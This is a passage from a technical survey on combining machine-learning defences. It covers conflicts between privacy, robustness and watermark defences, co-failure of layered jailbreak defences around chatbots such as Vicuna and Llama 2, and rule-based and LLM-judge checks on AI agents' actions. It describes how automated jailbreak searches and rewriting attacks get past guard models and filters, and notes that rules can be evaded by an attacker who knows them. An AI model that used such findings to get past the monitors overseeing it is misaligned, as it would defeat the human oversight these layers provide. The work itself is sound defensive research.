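Def\Con gave the right answer for seven of eight pairs of defences that other researchers had already tested. It wrongly predicted a conflict between differential privacy and a watermark for data sets. The watermark's images resembled the rest of the data, so private training didn't suppress it. But the designers had refined the procedure using earlier research, so this score is weak evidence of how well it handles new pairs.

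The designers then tested 30 new pairs on small pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, and counted a pair as conflicting if either defence got worse on either data set. Def\Con correctly classified all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicting ones, or 27 of the 30 in total. A rule that always predicted "no conflict" would have been right about 22. The designers therefore prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, which is (22/22 + 5/8)/2, or 81%. The paper's headline figure of 86% comes from a later step, in which they found settings that removed one of the conflicts Def\Con had missed.

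The procedure can approve pairs of defences that conflict, so it is not strictly sound. The most serious case was adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters to get rid of backdoors. On the clothing pictures, the model's accuracy on altered inputs fell from 77% with adversarial training alone to 46% with both defences. On the faces, it fell from 37% to zero. The designers suspect that robustness and backdoors rely on some of the same parameters.

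This mistake points to a gap in the questions. The designers say that defences may conflict because the later one removes a weakness that the earlier one uses or overrides the earlier one's changes. But Def\Con checks for overriding only when both defences act at the same stage. Adversarial training acts during training and pruning acts afterwards, so the developer goes to question 3 and gets the answer "no conflict".

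The designers also left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, such as adversarial training with differential privacy. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten. None of the tested pairs led to a prediction of conflict at question 2, so that part of the procedure remains untested. The designers acknowledge that a measured conflict does not prove that two defences can never work together, since they may have missed settings in which both would work.

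Def\Con checks combinations of three or more defences pair by pair. The designers tried a few combinations of three that Def\Con had approved and report that they worked. One combined adversarial training, explanations, and a watermark added to the model's outputs. On the clothing pictures, accuracy on altered inputs was 79% and the watermark was always detectable. But the error in the explanations was 0.96, up from 0.12 with no other defence, so it is doubtful that all three defences kept their full value.

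### Testing every combination

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) relies on experiments instead. Its software bundles each defence with the code it needs, assembles every valid combination, and scores each one on several measures, such as accuracy on altered images and resistance to membership inference.

Landseer judges a defence's effect by comparing a pipeline that contains it with the same pipeline without it. This comparison gives the defence's marginal effect on each separate score, given the other defences, but not its effect on the success of an attacker who picks the best route. A change below 2% counts as negligible, one between 2% and 5% as moderate, and one above 5% as severe.

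A defence that interferes with another may also do so in every larger combination that includes both. Landseer therefore looks for the smallest combination that shows the interference. Suppose adding defence A to defences B and C lowers accuracy on altered images. Landseer then checks A with B and A with C. If only A with C shows the same drop, and A alone doesn't, Landseer attributes the drop to that pair.

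The search starts with the largest combinations and moves to smaller ones only where it has found interference. If B cancelled the harm that A does to C, the search could miss that harm, which would then appear unexpectedly if an operator later removed B.

Sharma and colleagues had difficulty getting published defences to run. Of the 35 they surveyed, 11 had no public code. They dropped four more because they worked on tables of data, not images, and another six because of bugs they couldn't fix. They fully integrated 11 of the remaining 14 into Landseer, which gave about 700 combinations.

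They compared their results for 15 pairs with earlier research. The results agreed with at least one earlier paper on 13 pairs and contradicted at least one on three. For example, they confirmed that adversarial training conflicts with backdoor watermarks and with removing backdoors afterwards. Def\Con had wrongly classed the second combination as compatible.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* counts adversarial training and explanations as compatible, but Sharma and colleagues found that explanations got worse with adversarial training. They used a different explanation method, model and data set, which may account for the difference. The earlier paper's results were also mixed, as adding adversarial training raised the explanation error from 0.12 to 0.22 on the clothing pictures but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.15 on the faces.

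The other two contradictions involve fingerprints. Szyller and Asokan found that fingerprints work alongside adversarial training and differential privacy, but Sharma and colleagues found interference in both cases. They point out that the earlier study reported how well the fingerprints worked but not how well the other defence did. The criticism is fair, since a test for conflict should measure both defences, but it probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A fingerprint of this kind leaves the model unchanged, so it has no obvious way to weaken the model's robustness or privacy. Differences in the models, data or scores seem more likely causes.

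### Stage and order

Landseer's results suggest that the timing of a defence affects how it interacts with other defences. Removing backdoors after training conflicted with adversarial training, but removing outliers from the data before training improved the scores of both defences by more than 5%. Adversarial training also conflicted with fingerprints, while a method that makes a finished model more robust did not. Both comparisons change the tool as well as the stage, so they don't isolate the effect of timing.

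The order of two defences at the same stage can matter too, sometimes only when the developer also uses a third. Outlier removal and watermarking both change the data before training, and their order made no difference when a developer used only these two. When the pipeline also included adversarial training, or backdoor removal after training, the results were better when outlier removal came first. With adversarial training, swapping the order changed watermark detection by more than 5%.

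A possible explanation is that outlier removal, when it comes second, deletes some of the watermarked examples and leaves enough for the watermark to survive ordinary training but not a further defence. Sharma and colleagues don't test this. Whatever the cause, their finding is a problem for any method that checks defences only in pairs, because the order has no visible effect until the third defence is added.

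Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. When Sharma and colleagues check whether a published defence works as reported, they treat a difference of 3% as typical variation between runs, yet they count a change of just over 2% as moderate interference. With about 700 combinations and several scores for each, chance alone could produce many such findings. Some severe effects are also puzzling. Adding explanations to one pipeline of five defences improved the model's robustness by more than 5%, although explanations don't change the model. Repeated runs would help show whether this effect was real.

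Landseer's evidence also comes from one small network, ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues kept each defence's original training method and did not search for settings that might let two defences work together. Some of the interference they report may therefore come from mismatched training methods rather than from the defences themselves.

### Prediction or experiment?

Def\Con takes almost no effort to apply, and a developer can use it before writing any code. Testing every combination of defences soon takes a lot of computation. Eleven defences that can each be on or off give 2,048 combinations, even in a fixed order, and each new defence doubles the number. Landseer reduces the work by leaving out combinations whose parts don't fit together and by reusing early steps that several pipelines share, but it still has to train many models.

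Prediction takes little compute, but its errors add up in larger stacks. Def\Con approved 25 of the 30 new pairs, and three of those 25 (12%) conflicted. A stack of five defences contains ten pairs. If each approved pair independently had a 12% chance of a hidden conflict, the chance of at least one in the stack would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. This is a rough illustration, because 25 pairs are a small sample and conflicts are unlikely to be independent, but it suggests that approving every pair is a weak basis for approving the whole stack.

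Experimental results can also fail to hold for another system. In the Def\Con tests, a watermark in the training data and one in the model's outputs worked together on pictures of clothing but, at the standard settings, not on faces. Waheed and colleagues likewise found that side effects varied greatly with the data, the model and the settings. Landseer's catalogue of combinations is therefore also a prediction for a developer with a different model, and it doesn't explain the causes, which would help the developer judge whether it applies.

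The two methods work best together. A developer can first use the rules to discard combinations that are likely to fail, which leaves far fewer to test. This would rarely rule out a good combination, because Def\Con was right about eight of the nine pairs, old and new, for which it predicted a conflict. The developer can then test the remaining combinations on the actual model and data, applying the defences in the order in which they will run.

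These tests also have to include risks that none of the chosen defences addresses. Def\Con checks only whether one defence harms another. For example, it accepts adversarial training combined with a fingerprint, even though adversarial training can reveal information about people in the training data and a fingerprint does not protect them.

Landseer covers more risks at once, but Sharma and colleagues assume that combining threats creates no class of attack beyond those the separate defences address. Pang and colleagues' experiments on joint tampering and Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on poisoning that aids membership inference give reason to doubt this assumption.

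## Do layered defences fail together?

Defences that don't weaken each other can still let the same attacks through. An operator who puts several imperfect layers around a chatbot expects each one to catch some of what the others miss. How much the extra layers help depends on how often two layers miss the same attack (co-failure).

### The multiplication argument

Suppose two layers of defence each let through 10% of attacks. If the second layer is as effective against attacks that got past the first as it is against any others, the two together let through 10% of 10%, or 1%. Seven such layers would let through one attack in ten million.

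In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) applies this argument to a seven-layer design for government chatbots. Patil treats the chance of an attack getting past every layer as the product of the layers' separate failure rates, and expects layering to make successful attacks ten to a hundred times rarer, even after allowing for some correlation. In a simulation, four of the layers together detected about 73% of attacks.

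Multiplying the rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that two layers let through, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent. For any two layers that see the same inputs,

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. If two defences fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the covariance of their failures is P(both fail) − p₁p₂, and the standard deviations are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

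If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are uncorrelated, the pair lets through 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair lets through 0.01 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 5.5%, more than five times as much. At a correlation of 1, it lets through 10%, so the second layer adds no protection.

A low correlation doesn't always mean two layers complement each other, because the correlation can reach 1 only if both layers have the same failure rate. Suppose one layer lets through 3% of attacks and the other 65%, and every attack that beats the stricter layer also beats the laxer one. The laxer layer then adds nothing, yet the correlation is only 0.13.

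### Evidence from redundant software

Software engineers had the same problem decades earlier. To make critical systems more reliable, some had separate teams each write a version of the same program, ran all the versions together and used the majority's answer. They calculated the combined system's reliability by assuming that the versions would fail independently.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students agreed not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared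 the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

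The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some advocates of redundant software of misrepresenting their work. Their original paper covered only one application and did not claim that redundancy never works. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that, in the same experiment, groups of three programs that took a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average did not guarantee a benefit for any particular system.

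### Why difficulty alone makes layers fail together

Joint failures can also happen without shared misunderstandings. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that if some inputs are harder than others, even programs written entirely separately will fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure rates predicts.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

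P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result of multiplication. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only when every input is equally hard. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence that the defences fail independently.

The same reasoning applies to layers around a chatbot. Suppose one harmful request in ten has a 91% chance of getting past any given layer, and the rest have a 1% chance. Each layer then lets through 10% of requests overall. About 8.3% of requests get past two layers (0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01²), even though the layers fail independently on any particular request. A request that gets past one layer is probably one of the hard ones to stop, so it will probably get past the other too.

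Correlated failures can greatly increase the number of versions a system needs. In an example with an assumed spread of difficulty across inputs, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that developers build by different methods, A and B, with different difficulties for the same input. The variance is then replaced by a covariance:

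P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than the product of their failure rates. This is the best argument for combining very different layers, such as a filter for strange-looking text and a guard model that classifies requests by their meaning. However, Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system without measuring it. They also warn that a very different method may be so much less reliable that the pair is worse than two programs built by the better method.

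These models assume a fixed mix of inputs, like the one a reactor's safety system might face. But an attacker chooses the inputs and can look for those that every layer misses. Measuring co-failure therefore requires deciding what the attacker is allowed to do.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people may mean when they say that layers fail together. They use "behaviour" to mean something harmful the attacker wants from the chatbot, and "prompt" to mean one wording of the request for it.

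| Quantity | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Attack each layer separately, then compare which behaviours the attacker obtained | Whether the same behaviours are reachable past each layer, possibly with different prompts |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Give every layer the same prompts | Whether one prompt gets past both layers |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attack all the layers at once | How often the attacker beats the system as deployed |

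A stack might combine a filter that blocks unnatural text with a guard model that blocks recognisably harmful requests. A fluent prompt for a harmful behaviour may pass the filter but be caught by the guard model, while a garbled prompt for the same behaviour may pass the guard model but be caught by the filter. Each layer is vulnerable on that behaviour, but neither prompt gets past both. The correlation formula applies only to results on the same prompts, so using it with results from separate attacks would overstate how often these layers fail together.

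The failure of these two prompts doesn't show that the stack is safe either. An attacker who faces both layers may find another prompt that gets past both, or may find that none does. A layer can also change what later layers receive, for instance by adding an instruction to the prompt. Attacks can therefore succeed against the stack more or less often than tests of each layer alone suggest.

Alotaibi and Ahmed made this mistake in an earlier version of their work. They described defences as failing on the same inputs, although they had used different prompts for each defence.

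### Seven layers around a chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven layers around two open chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Vicuna was the main test case because it is easier to jailbreak, and measuring how failures overlap requires enough failures to compare. For each layer, they ran an automated search for prompts that would elicit each of 100 harmful behaviours. They ran the search three times with different random starting points, giving 300 attempts per layer. They then repeated the experiment with a second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts.

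The table shows the attack success rate on Vicuna with one defence layer at a time. A probe is a small classifier that reads a chatbot's internal activity.

| Layer | How it works | Automated search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the chatbot finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks prompts with unusual surface statistics | 0.74 | 0.24 |
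| Early-layer probe | Reads the chatbot's activity at an early stage | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the activity at a middle stage | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusals | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Has the chatbot answer four slightly altered copies and follows the majority | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and answers with a separate network | 0.03 | 0.19 |

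The two attacks lead to opposite conclusions about which layers to keep. The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the automated search, while the refusal-priming prompt provided none. The refusal-priming prompt worked best against the rewriting attack, where the guard model's 0.19 was close to the undefended 0.22. The comparison with the undefended system may be a little unfair to the guard model, because the attacks on defended systems involved more searching.

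The rewriting attack tried a median of 24 prompts per behaviour, against 720 for the search. This could explain why it did worse against most layers, but not why it did better against the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard model recognises the search's prompts as jailbreaks, whereas the rewriting attack makes the request look harmless. An estimate made by multiplying the layers' failure rates would be six times higher with the guard model's rate under the rewriting attack than with its rate under the search.

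### A control with no defence

For the attacks on separate layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated how strongly each pair of layers' failures correlated across the 100 behaviours. Under the automated search, the 15 pairs that excluded the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

As a control, they then ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no defence. The average correlation between two of these runs was 0.620, although there were no layers to share a weakness. Only five of the 15 pairs of layers exceeded this figure, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the average ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, and each pair's correlation was even more uncertain, so no pair was clearly more correlated than the control. The rewriting attack led to the same conclusion, with a control correlation of 0.296 that pairs exceeded by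 at most 0.030.

The experiment can't attribute the overlap to particular combinations of defences. This doesn't mean that the layers fail independently, since independence would give correlations near zero. Without the control, a developer might have replaced one of two probes because their correlation was the highest, even though two attacks on a bare chatbot overlap about as much.

The guard model's correlations with other layers were much lower, between 0.014 and 0.110, mainly because it seldom failed. A layer that lets through 3% of attacks can't have a high correlation with one that lets through 70%, so these figures are weak evidence of valuable diversity.

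### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

Most of the overlap on Vicuna comes from some behaviours being harder to obtain than others, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each behaviour's difficulty by how often the attacker obtained it with no defence. Controlling for difficulty reduced the average correlation between layers, excluding the guard model, from 0.585 to 0.171, a fall of 71%. A different method, which estimates difficulty from all the runs at once, attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty.

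On Llama 2, controlling for difficulty reduced the average correlation by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. With the rewriting attack on Vicuna, the reduction was 48%. Developers therefore cannot assume that the share due to difficulty in one system will be the same in another. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports a similarly wide range for AI judges of agents' actions, from 32% to 62%, depending on how its author measured difficulty and defined a miss.

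What remains after this adjustment may have causes other than the layers' designs. The harmful behaviours all come from one benchmark and may share other features, and the same automated judge scored every answer.

### Could scoring errors explain the correlations?

A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent it the same material twice, it changed its verdict in 4.7% of cases, so they had it judge each distinct answer five times and took the majority verdict. To measure the remaining inconsistency, they compared two separate sets of verdicts on identical answers and found an average correlation of 0.926. Two runs of the attack had a correlation of only 0.620, so most of the variation came from the attack rather than the judge.

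The judge also refused to assess 240 of 8,003 answers. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most layers. A second judge, from a different developer, classified 167 of the 240 as successful attacks.

One of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers by hand without seeing the automated verdicts. For most of them, the automated judge had refused or been inconsistent. The researcher counted 494 successful attacks and the automated judges counted 402, so the published success rates may be too low. With the human labels, the control fell only to 0.594, and no pair of layers without the guard model exceeded it. The main finding doesn't depend on the automated verdicts, though one person's judgement is a limited check.

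### When every layer gets the same prompt

Alotaibi and Ahmed next collected 800 final prompts from one round of searches and gave all of them to every layer. On Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked a single prompt. Both passed on the chatbot's own answers, so their results were identical to those of a chatbot with no defence. A correlation of 1.000 would normally mean that the two layers had exactly the same blind spot.

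Both layers were set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and the attacker's prompts were similar enough to ordinary instructions to get through. The same likelihood filter blocked every prompt from another attack, which adds a fixed string of unnatural text. A correlation measured on one set of prompts may therefore depend more on those prompts and the layers' settings than on how the layers work.

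The number of prompts a defence blocks can also be a misleading measure of how well it protects. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended chatbot. The token-anomaly check had a correlation of only 0.520 because many of the 295 prompts it blocked would have worked. Testers can detect this difference only if they also give the prompts to the undefended model.

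This part of the study used one round of searches, so it could not estimate how much the correlations would vary between rounds.

### Attacking the whole stack

The next table compares the results of direct attacks on stacks of defences around Vicuna with two predictions. The first multiplies the attack success rates measured against each layer separately. The second counts the behaviours that the attacker obtained against every layer in those separate tests, which allows for correlation between the results.

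| Layers | Multiplied rates | Behaviours obtained against every layer | Stack attacked directly | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Token-anomaly check and perturbation aggregator | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
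| All six layers except the guard model | 0.14 | 0.473 | 0.573 | 0.647 |

Multiplication was far off, especially for six layers. The prediction that allows for correlation was also too low in all five cases, by 0.067 to 0.100, and these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. No pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

The six-layer stack let through 0.573 of attacks, compared with 0.647 for the perturbation aggregator alone. This improvement of 0.074 is less than half the 0.174 predicted from the separate tests, and it is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two measured rates overlap slightly.

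Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers. Some of it probably has a simpler cause. The search is partly random, so two runs succeed on somewhat different behaviours even when nothing else has changed. Two runs against the undefended chatbot, each with a success rate of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on about

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

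of behaviours. A tester who treated these runs as tests of two layers would predict a residual of 0.67 for a system with no defences, although a single attack on it succeeds 0.74 of the time. That error of 0.07 is about the same size as the gaps for the four pairs.

The gaps show that counting only the behaviours obtained against every layer makes a stack look safer than it is, but they don't prove that the layers weaken each other against harmful prompts. Testers could reduce the error in this count by repeating each search and treating a behaviour as reachable if any run obtains it, but they would still need to attack the whole stack.

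With the guard model added to the other six layers, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone. Too few attacks succeeded to tell whether the other six layers helped. On Llama 2, none of 300 attacks beat all seven layers, while 1.3% beat the guard model alone and 14.7% succeeded with no defence. Without the guard model, the other six layers let through 6.3% of attacks, almost five times the 1.3% predicted from separate tests and slightly more than the best of the six let through alone.

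### Harmless requests

A stack also has to let harmless requests through, and testing the layers separately again underestimated how often it would refuse them. Any layer can block a request, so each additional layer can cause more false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8% of them with no defence, 26% with the guard model and 39% with the refusal-priming prompt.

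Overlap between the layers is an advantage in this case, because when two layers refuse the same harmless request, the user loses only one answer. If the seven layers had refused requests independently, together they would have refused 81% of them. In separate tests, 60% were refused by at least one layer, so their refusals overlapped considerably.

But the assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no layer had refused alone. Random variation in the search can't explain this, because there was no search for prompts and all three rounds gave the same result. The refusal-priming prompt changes the chatbot's instructions, and the perturbation aggregator then has the chatbot answer altered copies of the request, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

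Testers can investigate such failures one at a time. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of layered defences against prompt injection, examined 38 harmless tasks on which a stack of four defences had failed. It compared the full record of each task with records from the defences run separately and in smaller stacks, to determine whether one component or the combination had caused the failure.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to reveal excessive refusals. Without any layers, Vicuna refused 16%. The stack would probably refuse a far smaller share of ordinary traffic, because OR-Bench contains requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. The middle-layer probe, for example, blocked under 2% of the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold but 26% of the harmless counterparts, which also include requests that are easy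 to mistake for harmful ones. Still, a stack that refuses most borderline requests would be unusable for many purposes.

### Correlation shrinks the gain but doesn't remove it

None of this makes layering pointless. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, adding a second layer to a first lowers attack success by

p₁(1 − P(second layer fails | first layer fails)),

which is positive whenever the second layer blocks anything that gets past the first. For two layers that each let through 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, the second still reduces attack success from 10% to 5.5%. Multiplication promised 1%, but an operator may be glad to halve the number of successful attacks.

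The disappointing results for pairs of layers on Vicuna don't contradict this. Most of those layers stopped hardly any of the attacker's prompts on their own, so pairing them could add little protection, however correlated their failures were. The redundant programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually reliable, and combining them greatly improved reliability on average, even though their failures were correlated.

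### What the small models leave unsettled

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat date from 2023 and are much smaller and weaker than the leading chatbots of 2026. Some conclusions differ even between these two models. On the same prompts, for example, the perturbation aggregator reduced attack success on Vicuna but not on Llama 2. Neither set of correlations may apply to a current commercial system.

Such correlations are also hard to measure on better-protected models such as Llama 2. With no defence, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviours, so a few chance successes could change a correlation considerably. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared three undefended runs with each other, which gave correlations of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs they had only the first figure. No pair of layers exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. The third run produced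 the other two figures and showed that the control was too unstable to support any conclusion.

Independence between layers becomes harder to test as the layers improve. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for programs that must almost never fail. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that showing with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. Suppose two layers each let through one attack in a thousand, and an operator claims that together they let through one in a million. By the same reasoning, confirming this would take about 4.6 million attacks with none getting through, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

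The layers' failures overlap more than difficulty alone explains, and the reason is also unclear. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the cause to be that all the layers surround the same chatbot, but their results don't require this explanation. Testing it would mean changing the chatbot while keeping the layers the same. Their stack also contained only one guard model, so the study can't show whether two guard models trained on similar examples miss the same attacks, which is a plausible risk for commercial stacks. The study covers only single-message jailbreaks, not prompt injection or longer conversations, and each attack used one method throughout. A real attacker could switch between the automated search and the rewriting attack, and would benefit because a different layer stopped each one.

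## How much of the protection comes from each defence?

Testing a defence alone doesn't show how much protection it adds to a system with other defences, because some of the attacks it stops would have failed anyway. Another defence might have caught them, or the chatbot might have refused to answer. To measure what a defence adds, testers have to compare the same system with and without it. Researchers do this in several ways, and a defence can look essential by one method and nearly useless by another.

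### Rules and judges

AI agents can run commands, delete files and send data, so operators often check each action before the agent carries it out. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang compared two kinds of check. The first is a layer of 174 fixed rules that match dangerous patterns in an action's text. The second is a judge, a language model that reads the action and gives a verdict. Yang used four judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

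Each layer could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", and "review" sends the action to a human. Yang ran all five layers on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. In the table, one of these 560 counts as missed if the layer returned "allow" or "warn".

| Pair of layers | Miss rate of each layer alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
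| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Alone, the rules missed more dangerous actions than Haiku did, but they worked better than Haiku when combined with Opus. Opus caught 68 of the 75 actions that the rules missed, but only 30 of the 59 that Haiku missed.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang also expresses these results as a number of layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of dangerous actions, together they miss gⁿ. For a real stack, let P be the measured joint miss rate and g the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Solving gⁿ = P gives

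n = ln P / ln g.

This is the stack's number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning how many independent layers with a miss rate of g would do as well as the stack. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions and both missed 29, so for this pair

n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) ≈ 1.32.

By this measure, the second judge adds about a third as much protection as an independent layer would. The rules and Opus score 2.06, slightly above 2, because their misses coincided slightly less often than they would have if they were independent. The measure uses the same information as the correlation between failures together with the separate miss rates, but is easier to interpret.

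A high score can still mislead when the layers differ greatly in quality. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 86%, and every attack that gets past the first also gets past the second. The second layer adds no protection, yet the formula gives a score of 1.88. Yang therefore reports each score alongside its floor, the lowest score possible given the layers' miss rates. The floor is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, so neither pair's score has this problem.

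The number also doesn't measure safety. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks count as two full layers, but together they still let through a quarter of attacks.

### What one more layer catches

An operator who already has a stack of defences needs to know how many of the misses that remain a new layer would catch. The three Claude judges together missed 32 of the 560 dangerous actions when Yang also counted "review" as a miss. The next table uses the same count to show the effect of adding one more layer.

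| Layer added to the three Claude judges | Its own miss rate | Remaining misses it catches | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 13 of 32 | 19 |
| Rules | 13.9% | 28 of 32 | 4 |

An operator who chose by the separate miss rates would pick GPT-5.5 over the rules and end up with almost five times as many misses. In this stack, the rules have a marginal effect of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5.5.

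Improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But in a stack with any three of the four judges, the added rules caught no dangerous actions that the judges and the original rules had both missed. Nearly all the pack's new catches came from one test set, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. By contrast, a crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, but caught two or three of the actions that each three-judge stack missed.

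The pack is only one example, and it newly caught fewer than 20 actions. It shows that a defence's separate score can improve while the stack's protection stays the same, but not how often this happens.

### Does "send to a human" count as a catch?

The answer "review" neither stops nor allows an action. GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, the rules gave it for three, and the Claude judges gave it for between two and 17. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and was by far the most accurate judge. If it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% and did only slightly better than Opus.

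Whether a request for human review counts as a catch also affects how much GPT-5.5 appears to add to the three Claude judges. It caught 21 of their remaining misses if such requests count, but eight of the 21 were requests for review. Yang lists five conclusions as reversed by this choice, though in some cases an effect only became smaller or more consistent. Each time, counting "review" as a catch favoured the judge that asked for it most often.

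The lenient count is reasonable if a human examines these actions and usually decides correctly. If nobody is available, a layer that refers difficult cases to a human may add only delay. Yang's experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show which count is better. Yang recommends reporting both.

### Where the rules stop helping

No attacker adapted to any of these layers. Someone who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them, leaving only the judges to catch it. The joint miss rate of 1.3% is an average over a fixed collection of actions, so it can't serve as a worst-case estimate.

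Even without an attacker, the result depends on the test set. Yang developed the rules and had already used two of the three test sets to tune or correct them. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of those sets but 52.9% in the third. On the third set, a judge paired with the rules beat a pair of judges in at most one of 12 comparisons. In another test, on risky scripts from a different team, the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between the overlap expected if they were independent and the greatest possible.

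The study detected no correlation between rules and judges, but Yang notes that this does not establish independence, because most of the intervals were too wide. The evidence that judges overlap with each other is much stronger. The overlap held for a judge from a third developer, DeepSeek, whose pairs with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34 by the stricter count, so using judges from different companies may not help much.

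The overlap also varied less than the separate scores. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions in the main test, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a repeat under somewhat different conditions. In the repeat, the judges still overlapped heavily with each other, and the rules still overlapped little with the judges. Yang noticed during the main test that the provider had answered 50 of 112 batches for Opus with an older version than the one requested. Usually the only sign was the version name recorded with each answer, so a tester who didn't save it could have compared different models without knowing.

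### Who refused, the guard model or the chatbot?

A chatbot behind a guard model can also refuse harmful requests itself. Testers usually report only how often the whole system refuses or fails, so readers may credit the guard model with every refusal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources of refusals.

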